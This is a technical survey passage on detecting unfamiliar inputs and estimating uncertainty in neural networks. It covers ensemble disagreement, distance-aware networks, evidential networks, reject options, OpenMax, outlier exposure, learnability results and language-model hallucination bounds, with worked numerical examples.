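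D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good detection can conflict with good generalisation. A model generalises well from few examples when its prior rules out most wrong functions, but detection requires a prior that allows a wide range of functions, so that they disagree where there are no data. They illustrate this with 35 noisy points from a sine wave. A kernel that allows only periodic functions had about half the test error of a radial kernel (0.014 compared with 0.029). But its predictive uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, while the radial kernel's increased there.

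If the wave continues outside the range, the periodic model gives correct answers where the radial model gives none, which is the desired behaviour under covariate shift. If something else begins there, the periodic model's confidence is a flaw because its predictions are wrong. The example shows only that the conflict can occur. In the digit experiment, the radial kernels were slightly more accurate than the rectifier kernel and no better at detecting clothing, so the results do not follow the proposed trade-off.

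### More familiar data, less disagreement

Li and colleagues have a different objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. The posterior narrows as familiar data accumulate, and with unlimited data no uncertainty about the parameters remains. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

In the example of two bell curves, four times as much data roughly halves the standard deviation of the slope. If that standard deviation starts at 1, the confidence at x = 10 rises from 95.9% to 99.8% with four times as much data and to 99.998% with 16 times as much, although x = 10 is as unfamiliar as before.

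Li and colleagues tested the argument on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used the Laplace approximation to estimate the posterior distribution over its weights. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of a single network with fixed weights. The features did not change, so the experiment isolates the effect of the posterior but leaves out any improvement more data could bring to the features.

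The argument also assumes that enough familiar data will determine every parameter. That is plausible for one layer trained on fixed features, but not for a whole network. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights on that pixel keep their prior distribution.

Young uses a simple case to prove that more data need not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Every training input is x = 0, and its label is a coin flip. At x = 1, the label equals a hidden bit that is independent of the coin flips. A correct posterior therefore still has one bit of epistemic uncertainty at x = 1 after any number of training examples, though one example at x = 1 would remove it all.

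However, an ensemble's disagreement may not reflect its epistemic uncertainty. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many random instances of a noisy version of this problem, where the true value is 0.53 bits. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every network learned that the best prediction was 50/50. Most ensembles instead learn from one fixed dataset. For linear models with more parameters than examples, Young proves that the disagreement then depends on the size of the random starting weights. Doubling these weights quadruples the variance between the models' predictions, even with the same data.

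The size of an ensemble also limits how much its members can disagree. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, point out that the epistemic term for M networks cannot exceed log M, which is about 2.3 bits for five networks. They tested an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers, removing the most uncertain images first. Ranking by the epistemic term left more errors among the remaining images than ranking by the aleatoric term or by softmax confidence. This test counts mistakes on familiar photographs as well as unfamiliar ones, which favours scores that also respond to ambiguity.

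### How disagreement changes with scale

Language models make it possible to measure how much of their error an ensemble reveals. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from the loss on the next token. Some of it is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. They treat the rest as epistemic uncertainty and split it into two parts:

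average loss of the members − irreducible loss = (average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − irreducible loss)

The first part on the right is visible. If the ensemble averages its members' log-probabilities, this part equals the average divergence between the ensemble's prediction and each member's, so it is zero when they all agree. The second part is invisible because it consists of errors that averaging does not remove, including those that all the members share. For example, if the members have an average loss of 2.0, the ensemble has a loss of 1.9 and the irreducible loss is 1.5, then 0.1 is visible and 0.4 is invisible, so disagreement reveals only 20% of the members' reducible loss.

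Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts in several families of language models and found that each shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, N. For pairs of Qwen models, the visible part (the disagreement) is proportional to N^−0.118 and the invisible part to N^−0.276. A tenfold increase in model size therefore reduces the disagreement by about 24% (10^−0.118 = 0.76) and the invisible error by about 47% (10^−0.276 = 0.53). In the example above, the visible share would rise from 20% to about 26%.

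The invisible part fell faster than the visible part in all six series of models. So larger models disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of their remaining error. The 47% is less certain than the 24% because it depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. Each Qwen pair also combines two model generations with different training data, so some of the disagreement comes from those differences rather than from chance.

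These results limit how far the posterior-narrowing argument applies to ensembles. In small character-level models, disagreement changed little with more training data beyond about 25 bytes of text per parameter. Separately trained networks can reach different peaks of the posterior, whereas the samples in Li and colleagues' last-layer approximation share one.

Disagreement was also higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and computer-checkable proofs. This suggests it carries some information about unfamiliarity. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report only averages over whole collections, which don't show how well disagreement identifies individual foreign texts. Disagreement is also higher for tokens that are hard to predict, even in ordinary text, and it falls as models get larger, including on specialised text. A threshold chosen for one model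 could therefore miss unfamiliar text in a larger one.

Cheap ensembles reveal less. One way to save computation is to train a single model for a while and then continue with several copies, each seeing the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully separate training, the share of disagreement lost is about

0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445.

Copies that separate after 10% of training lose about 31% of the disagreement, and those that separate halfway lose 63%. Extrapolating to copies that separate after 90% of training gives a loss of 82%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all the weights. Methods that sample variations of one pretrained model therefore probably miss much of the uncertainty that separately trained models would reveal.

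Rewarding the members for disagreeing made them disagree more, but it also made each one less accurate, which largely cancelled the added benefit to the ensemble.

### Building distance into a single network

Another approach is to design one network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, justify this by considering the worst case. When nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, the true label could be the worst one for the model, so the safest prediction gives every class the same probability. The ideal classifier therefore mixes its ordinary prediction with a uniform one, weighting the ordinary prediction by the probability that the input is familiar. Ordinary logits do not provide this probability, because they depend on an input's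 distance from the boundaries between classes, not from the training data.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has a radial kernel, so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data in feature space. It also restricts the earlier layers so that they roughly preserve distances between inputs. Without this restriction, the network could give an airplane the same features as a cat, and the new last layer could not distinguish them.

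The restriction relies on residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalization limits the weights so that g differs between two inputs by at most α times the distance between them. If α is below 1, the correction cannot cancel that distance entirely. Over L layers that keep the same number of dimensions, the distance is multiplied by at least (1−α)ᴸ and at most (1+α)ᴸ. With ten layers and α = 0.1, these bounds are 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, they are 0.001 and 58, so distances could still shrink almost to zero. Liu and colleagues note that networks that reduce an image to fewer numbers cannot strictly preserve distances, and that too tight a limit makes the network less able to learn.

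Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, keeps the restriction but not the special last layer. Developers train an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization and then fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. The density of an input's features measures how familiar it is, and the entropy of the softmax measures ambiguity between classes. Mukhoti and colleagues compared both methods with an ordinary network and an ensemble of five, which gave these AUROCs:

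| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers foreign | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 foreign | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet foreign | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.815 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.828 |

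DDU uses a single network and roughly matches the ensemble. SNGP does worse than plain softmax entropy in two of the four columns. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes SNGP as equal to an ensemble at detection, but these figures do not support that. It also notes that SNGP ignores the uncertainty between different peaks of the posterior. The ensemble's epistemic term does about as well as its total uncertainty here, so the poor ranking that Aldomà and colleagues found does not hold in every test.

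Mukhoti and colleagues also show why it helps to distinguish familiarity from ambiguity. They added ambiguous digits to a standard set of handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but could not reliably separate either kind from clothing. Feature density separated clothing from digits in a residual network with spectral normalization, but their densities overlapped in two older kinds of network without these restrictions.

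DDU therefore still depends on what the features retain, and spectral normalization preserves distances between pixels rather than differences in meaning. A cartoon of a cat may be further from the training photographs than a photograph of an unknown animal is. Distance awareness would then make the network less confident on the cartoon, even if the network labelled it correctly. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested methods of this type under gradually increasing distribution shift. The methods detected foreign inputs well but were poorly calibrated, so users could not rely on the uncertainty to estimate how often the network was wrong on shifted inputs.

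### Evidential networks

An evidential network is meant to represent lack of knowledge directly by outputting a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. In the version that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed in 2018, the network assigns each class k a nonnegative amount of evidence eₖ. With K classes and S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S.

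| Evidence for three classes | Class probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 97, 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |

The network can thus distinguish, in a single pass, an unfamiliar input, with little evidence for any class, from an ambiguous one, with strong evidence for two. Sensoy and colleagues trained such a network on handwritten digits and found that it was far less certain about pictures of letters than an ordinary softmax network was.

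The weakness is in how the network learns the amount of evidence. Each training image usually has one label, and the probability of that label depends only on the ratios between the values eₖ + 1. With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 90%, and so does evidence of 89 and 9. Both fit the labels equally well, although the uncertainty is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Other parts of the loss, such as a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, must therefore determine the total, and training on familiar images does not require the total to be low on unfamiliar ones.

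Young cites a proof by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) that training a network to minimise a loss does not favour faithful estimates of this kind of uncertainty. Young also criticises a version for regression whose formula assumes that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, which is false in the hidden-bit example. The Posterior Network of Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) calculates the evidence for each class from the density of the input's features, rather than relying on a penalty to set the total. Its uncertainty therefore depends, like DDU's, on whether those features distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

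## Training a model to recognise inputs from no known class

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from familiar inputs and rely on confidence, density or disagreement differing for unfamiliar ones. Developers can also make rejection part of the task by giving the model a way to decline an input and, in most versions, training it on examples it should decline.

### Chow's reject option

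Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a classifier should abstain. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, predicting the most probable label has an expected loss of 1 − max p(y|x). The classifier should therefore reject the input when this exceeds c, that is, when its confidence is below 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that following the rule requires knowing only whether each probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value.

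In the example of two bell curves with means of −1 and +1, confidence is below 80% for values between −0.69 and 0.69. Rejecting these removes 33% of familiar inputs and lowers the share of inputs that get a wrong label from 15.9% to 4.5%. The average loss per input falls from 0.159 to 0.112.

The rule still accepts x = 10, because p(y|x) is computed as if one of the known classes produced the input. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, which applies to inputs near a boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, which applies to inputs far from the training data. Chow's rule provides only ambiguity rejection.

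A separate filter, such as Bishop's density test, can reject novel inputs before they reach the classifier. But Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes, and that training the classifier and the rejector as one model can improve both.

### Open-space risk

An ordinary classifier assigns a known label to every possible input, however far it is from the training data. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a measure of this problem. They call the region far from all known examples open space, and define the open-space risk of a class as

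R_O = (volume of open space that receives the label) / (total volume that receives the label).

In the example of two bell curves, suppose we consider only values up to 100 and count those above 5 as open space. A classifier that labels every positive value "+1" has an open-space risk of 95/100, or 95%. One that gives this label only to positive values up to 6, and rejects anything larger, has a risk of 1/6, or about 17%. A classifier that rejects everything has no open-space risk but is useless, so training should minimise the open-space risk plus a multiple of the error on the training data.

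Scheirer and colleagues applied this to the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a plane. Their version adds a second, parallel plane behind the known examples of one class, confining that class to the slab between the two planes. This reduces the open space assigned to the class, but that space is still infinite because the slab extends forever in the directions parallel to the planes.

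Open-space risk measures volume, not how often foreign inputs occur. An unknown animal that resembles a cat may fall within the small region near the training cats, where accepting it adds nothing to the risk. The definition also doesn't specify how to measure distance, or whether to measure it between pixels or features.

### OpenMax, step by step

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measured distance between vectors of logits. An image of a shark usually raises the logits for other sharks and for whales as well, so the whole vector has a typical pattern for each class. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax of a trained network and needs no retraining:

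1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images is from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (they used 20). This distribution is a standard model for extreme values.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to the average of each of the ten highest-scoring classes. The Weibull distribution turns each distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
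4. Reduce each of these logits in proportion to the outlier probability, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes, and add the amounts removed to a new logit for "unknown".
5. Apply the softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an image from no known class has logits of 8 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", which the ordinary softmax turns into a 99% probability for "cat". If the image's outlier probability for "cat" is 0.9, and we revise only the "cat" logit, 7.2 of its 8 points move to "unknown". The new logits are 0.8, 3, 1 and 7.2, and "unknown" gets 98%. For a typical cat with the same original logits and an outlier probability of 0.05, only 0.4 points move, and "cat" still gets 99%.

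Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ImageNet photographs from the network's training classes, 15,000 photographs from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which researchers had constructed so that networks would confidently classify them as objects that people don't see in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, because these raise one class's logit without producing the rest of that class's usual pattern of logits.

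OpenMax often fails to reject unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as another kind of shark. Bendale and Boult proved that it limits open-space risk, but the proof relies on distances between logit vectors, so it does not help when a foreign object produces the same logits as a familiar one. They also recommend choosing the method's settings with a sample of foreign images, so OpenMax makes some assumptions about what unknown inputs look like. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) later got better results with *MetaMax*, which models the logits directly, without class averages or distances.

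### Outlier exposure and the extra class

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure in 2018. Developers collect a large set of varied inputs that belong to none of the known classes, and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the K known classes when it sees one. The loss is

L = average of [−log p(y|x)] over familiar examples + λ × average of [−(1/K) Σ log p(k|x′)] over outliers x′,

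where the sum runs over all K classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, the outlier term is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the term rises to 4.15.

The alternative is to add a class for "none of these". The network gets an extra logit, and the outliers become ordinary training examples with the extra class as their label.

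Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that the two methods estimate the same quantity. Let p(in|x) be the probability that an input x comes from the familiar data rather than from the outlier set. In outlier exposure, a fraction p(in|x) of the training examples at x have real labels, and the rest have the even distribution as their target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so the ideal output is

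p(in|x) × p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) × 1/K.

Suppose there are ten classes, and an input has a 20% chance of being familiar and, if familiar, a 95% chance of being a cat. After outlier exposure, the ideal network's confidence in "cat" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 27%. With an extra class, the ideal network assigns 80% to "none of these", 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% to "cat", and the remaining 1% to the other nine classes combined.

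The scores can still rank inputs differently, because confidence also depends on how clear the label is:

| Input | Chance of being familiar | Top class, if familiar | Confidence after outlier exposure | Extra class: top known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear familiar cat | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.855 |
| Ambiguous familiar image | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Probably foreign, cat-like | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

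Confidence after outlier exposure barely separates the last two inputs, the ambiguous image and the foreign one. If all ten labels would be equally likely were an image familiar, the ideal confidence is 10%, however likely the image is to be familiar. The probability of the extra class distinguishes ambiguity from novelty, since it is 10% for the ambiguous image and 80% for the foreign one.

This analysis also applies to density models. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that a perfect density p(x) ranks inputs in the same order as a perfect classifier that separates familiar inputs from uniform noise. Learning to tell photographs of cats from random pixels need not help much in recognising photographs of airplanes as unfamiliar. Outlier exposure uses natural images instead of noise, which makes it a more relevant way to estimate the density ratio that plain density models leave out.

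### How far the training outliers reach

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages, a large, varied collection of photographs, as the outlier set. The table shows accuracy on familiar images and the FPR@95 on foreign ones. The last column is an average over seven foreign test sets, none of which was used in training.

| Training and score | Accuracy | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 | Average |
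|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, confidence | 95.2% | 48% | 76% | 60% | 53% |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 95.1% | 10% | 0.5% | 54% | 15% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 95.2% | 2% | 1% | 72% | 19% |
| Extra class, top known class | 95.2% | 8% | 6% | 55% | 17% |

The average error falls by about two thirds, and the choice of method matters little, as the theory predicts. But nearly all of the improvement is on images that look very different from CIFAR-10. On the more similar CIFAR-100, outlier exposure helps only slightly, and the extra class's probability is worse than ordinary confidence at recognising unfamiliar images. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one, outlier exposure raised the error from 81% to 85%.

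Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a network only to separate familiar images from outliers. Its FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 was 84%, against 78% for a network that shared its features with a classifier. Learning the classes therefore helped somewhat with recognising images from no known class.

Li and colleagues tested the extra class in a much smaller setting. Their network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none of these". It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. This is an extreme case, since anyone using the method in practice would include far more than two outlier classes. A broader collection covers more possibilities, but developers of a self-driving car, for example, cannot collect every kind of object that might appear on a road.

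Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at classifying altered versions of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. It improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than ten points. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unusual images may no longer classify a blurred picture of a cat correctly.

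The ideal solution does not cause this drop in accuracy, because mixing a prediction with an even distribution lowers its confidence without changing the most probable class. The drop must therefore come from how real networks learn, perhaps because small errors can change the most probable class once all the probabilities are close to 10%. Li and colleagues also found a drop on ordinary test images, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues, who did not test covariate shift, found almost no drop on ordinary images, so the effect probably depends on the outliers and the training procedure.

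### Guaranteed low confidence far from the data

Outlier exposure encourages low confidence on the outliers but does not guarantee it elsewhere. The confidence of a rectifier network trained this way can still approach 100% as an input moves away from the data, as Hein and colleagues proved for rectifier networks in general. In 2020 Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein published a method that prevents this. It uses the same formula for the ideal output, but computes p(in|x) from two explicit density models, one for familiar inputs and a wider one for outliers. Both are mixtures of normal distributions.

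In the example of two bell curves, suppose outliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and are as common in training as familiar inputs.

| Input x | Ordinary confidence | Chance of being familiar | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.85 | 82% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.002 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 50% |

Far from the data, the familiar density falls much faster than the outlier density, so the combined confidence approaches its minimum of 1/K in every direction, whatever the network's logits are. The formula also gives an upper bound on confidence for all inputs within a given distance of a point. Meinke and Hein used this bound to certify low confidence throughout neighbourhoods of noise images. A deliberate search of the same neighbourhoods found images on which most other methods were highly confident.

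The guarantee depends on distance from the training images, so it covers noise and other extreme inputs better than ordinary photographs of unknown objects. It also makes the classifier less confident on unusual inputs from known classes. For example, a value of 3 is rare but almost certainly belongs to class +1 if it comes from a known class, yet the classifier's confidence drops from 99.8% to 71%.

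### What is learnable without foreign examples

Each of these methods makes an assumption about unknown inputs, such as a set of outliers or a measure of distance. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could work without one. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

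No algorithm can learn the best detector for every possible combination of familiar and foreign inputs from familiar examples alone. Suppose familiar values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of all future inputs will be foreign. The foreign values might all lie between 8 and 10, or they might all lie between 0 and 2. In either case, the best detector rejects only the range where the foreign values lie and has an error rate of 10%. But the training data are the same in both cases, so no number of familiar examples can reveal which range to reject. Rejecting both gives an error rate of 20%.

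In this example, foreign values fall in the same range as familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved that even without such overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a small colour image of 32×32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions. A detector that accepted only images identical to a training example would eventually be right, but only after seeing nearly every familiar image that could occur.

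Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this negative result by allowing any detector at all. They also let the number of examples needed depend on the distribution, so that nobody has to be able to state it in advance. Detection was still not always learnable without overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Further assumptions do make it learnable:

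| Assumption | Learnable? | Can one bound the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A minimum gap between familiar and foreign inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a familiar region without holes or dents | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
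| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

If there is a gap of more than one unit between every foreign input and every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within one unit of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and as examples accumulate, it accepts nearly all familiar ones. But in an image space with thousands of dimensions, this could take an enormous number of examples. D'Angelo and Henning's digit experiment also showed that some foreign images are closer to the training data in pixel distance than some familiar ones are, so the images have no such gap in pixel distance. The gap would have to exist between their features, and training on labels does not ensure that.

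Fang and colleagues also considered the case where only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, as when developers work with a few fixed datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can be nearly optimal against every foreign distribution that might accompany it. This condition restricts which foreign distributions can occur, and developers cannot verify it from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which does not require a threshold, so the difficulty does not come merely from having to choose one.

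These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not imply that detectors fail on any particular dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have helpful properties such as a gap. The theory also agrees with the experiments that very different images are easier to detect than similar ones, which may overlap with the familiar data. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different algorithms for different situations. One way to adapt a detector is to use an outlier set, which provides information about unknown inputs that the theorems assume is unavailable.

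### Extra class names instead of extra images

Image-text models let developers describe unfamiliar inputs in words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its matching text similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with the vector of each class name, multiplies the similarities by about 100 and applies the softmax.

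If the only names are "cat" and "dog", a photograph of an airplane might have similarities of 0.20 and 0.19 to them, which gives "cat" a probability of 73%. If the developer adds the name "aircraft" and its similarity is 0.27, the two known classes together get a probability of only 0.1%, and the detector rejects the image. The added name works like an extra class but requires no outlier images.

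Developers often don't know which names to add. NegLabel, a 2024 method, searches a large dictionary for thousands of words whose vectors are unlike those of the known classes. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it had an average FPR@95 of 25% on four foreign datasets, compared with 43% for an earlier method that used the same CLIP model with only the known names. Its rate ranged from 2% on plants and animals to 44% on textures. Both averages include the Places dataset, where many images also show known objects, so some of the apparent errors are correct acceptances.

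The added words can also cause false alarms. If "dog" is a known class and "spaniel" is one of the added words, the detector may reject an image of a familiar dog. NegRefine (2025) removes proper nouns and subtypes of known classes from the list of added words, and changes the score for images that match several names at once.

Detection depends heavily on the list. In a 2026 test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the correct names of the foreign objects worked far better than names suggested by a language model. The training data for CLIP and similar models probably included many such objects, so these models can often recognise them when given the name. An object missing from the list is detected only if some other name on the list matches it more closely than any known class does.

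## Language models and questions beyond their knowledge

An image classifier can reject an unfamiliar input only if its developers add an extra class or a threshold. A chatbot can decline a question without either addition, because "I don't know" is one of the texts it can produce. Generative pretraining also lets it assign a probability to any text, including the user's prompt, so it has the p(x) that an ordinary classifier lacks.

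Chatbots still often answer with plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, when they lack the facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three leading chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

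### Likelihood, wording and knowledge

A language model's uncertainty about a question can refer to three quantities. The likelihood of the prompt measures how common such a text is. Confidence in the next words measures how concentrated the softmax is on a few tokens. Knowledge, in the sense that matters to the user, means that the model can reliably produce the correct answer. For a typical chatbot, they might combine like this:

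| Prompt | Likelihood of the prompt | Confidence in the next words | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | High | High | Yes |
| The same question, badly misspelled | Low | High | Yes |
| "Describe Paris in one sentence" | High | Low, because many openings are possible | Yes |
| The birthday of a little-known person | Fairly high | Low | No |
| A question that invites a popular misconception | High | High | No |

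The misspelled question is a case of covariate shift, and the model should answer it. The birthday question has a correct answer, but the training data did not contain it. Because the question has a familiar form, a detector of unusual prompts would probably not flag it.

A model's uncertainty about the next words also combines uncertainty about the facts and about the phrasing. If a model answers "10 cents" half the time and "$0.10" the other half, its answers have an entropy of one bit, although they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy excludes such differences in phrasing by grouping sampled answers that have the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, which is zero in this example.

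Sampled answers can agree on a wrong result, as a small model's did on a maths question in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). Semantic entropy was therefore low, but the network's internal activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write by gradually filling in masked text. They measured how much the draft changes along the way, and came close to the best sampling methods with up to 100 times less computational overhead.

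### Text likelihood as a detector

Long texts get low log-probabilities whatever their topic, so researchers usually use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether perplexity could detect texts from unfamiliar domains in models that summarise or translate. It was a poor detector, because its values for familiar and unfamiliar texts overlapped. The researchers got better results by measuring how far a text's features in the network were from those of the training texts, then subtracting their distance from those of a broad collection of general text.

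*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of correction to the likelihood itself, by comparing a text's likelihood under a model before and after fine-tuning for a particular domain. Suppose a long medical question has a log-likelihood of −180 under the original model and −150 under a version fine-tuned on medical text, while a short question about a recipe has −55 and −60. By the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone, the recipe question looks more familiar. But fine-tuning raised the medical question's log-likelihood by 30 and lowered the recipe question's by 5, so the comparison correctly ranks the medical question as more familiar. The original model roughly approximates the distribution of foreign text, so it provides the denominator of the density ratio, which the fine-tuned likelihood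 alone lacks.

This works when the familiar domain is narrow. A general chatbot's training data cover almost every subject, so there is no obvious foreign domain to detect. The model may also be unable to answer a question on a familiar subject. Sampled versions of Llama 3 did separate Samoan from English, and language models did disagree more on specialised text, but neither test measured whether the models could answer questions correctly.

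### Why a calibrated model invents birthdays

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which favours calibrated probabilities. If a model gives a set of texts a total probability of 70%, but those texts make up only 60% of the data, scaling their probabilities down lowers the loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

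Calibration doesn't prevent false statements, however. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, a calibrated model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it then writes out one of the dates, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, so its uncertainty was visible only when the answers were compared.

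They connect such errors to binary classification. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and let a language model count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

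The unknown birthday has one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies all of them as errors, including the true one. It therefore misclassifies half of the test, and δ is zero. The bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the actual rate.

Most facts are neither absent from the training data nor repeated thousands of times. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first linked the error rate to facts that appear exactly once. The idea comes from a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how often the next observation will be something new, which uses the share of observations seen only once so far. In the 2025 version, which allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer, a model trained on N examples of arbitrary facts has an error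 rate of at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%, where s is the share of facts that appear once. If s is 20% and the model is calibrated, the bound for birthdays is about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so it applies to birthdays and not to grammar. It also doesn't explain every false answer. Publications are usually mentioned in several places, for example, yet language models have often invented references.

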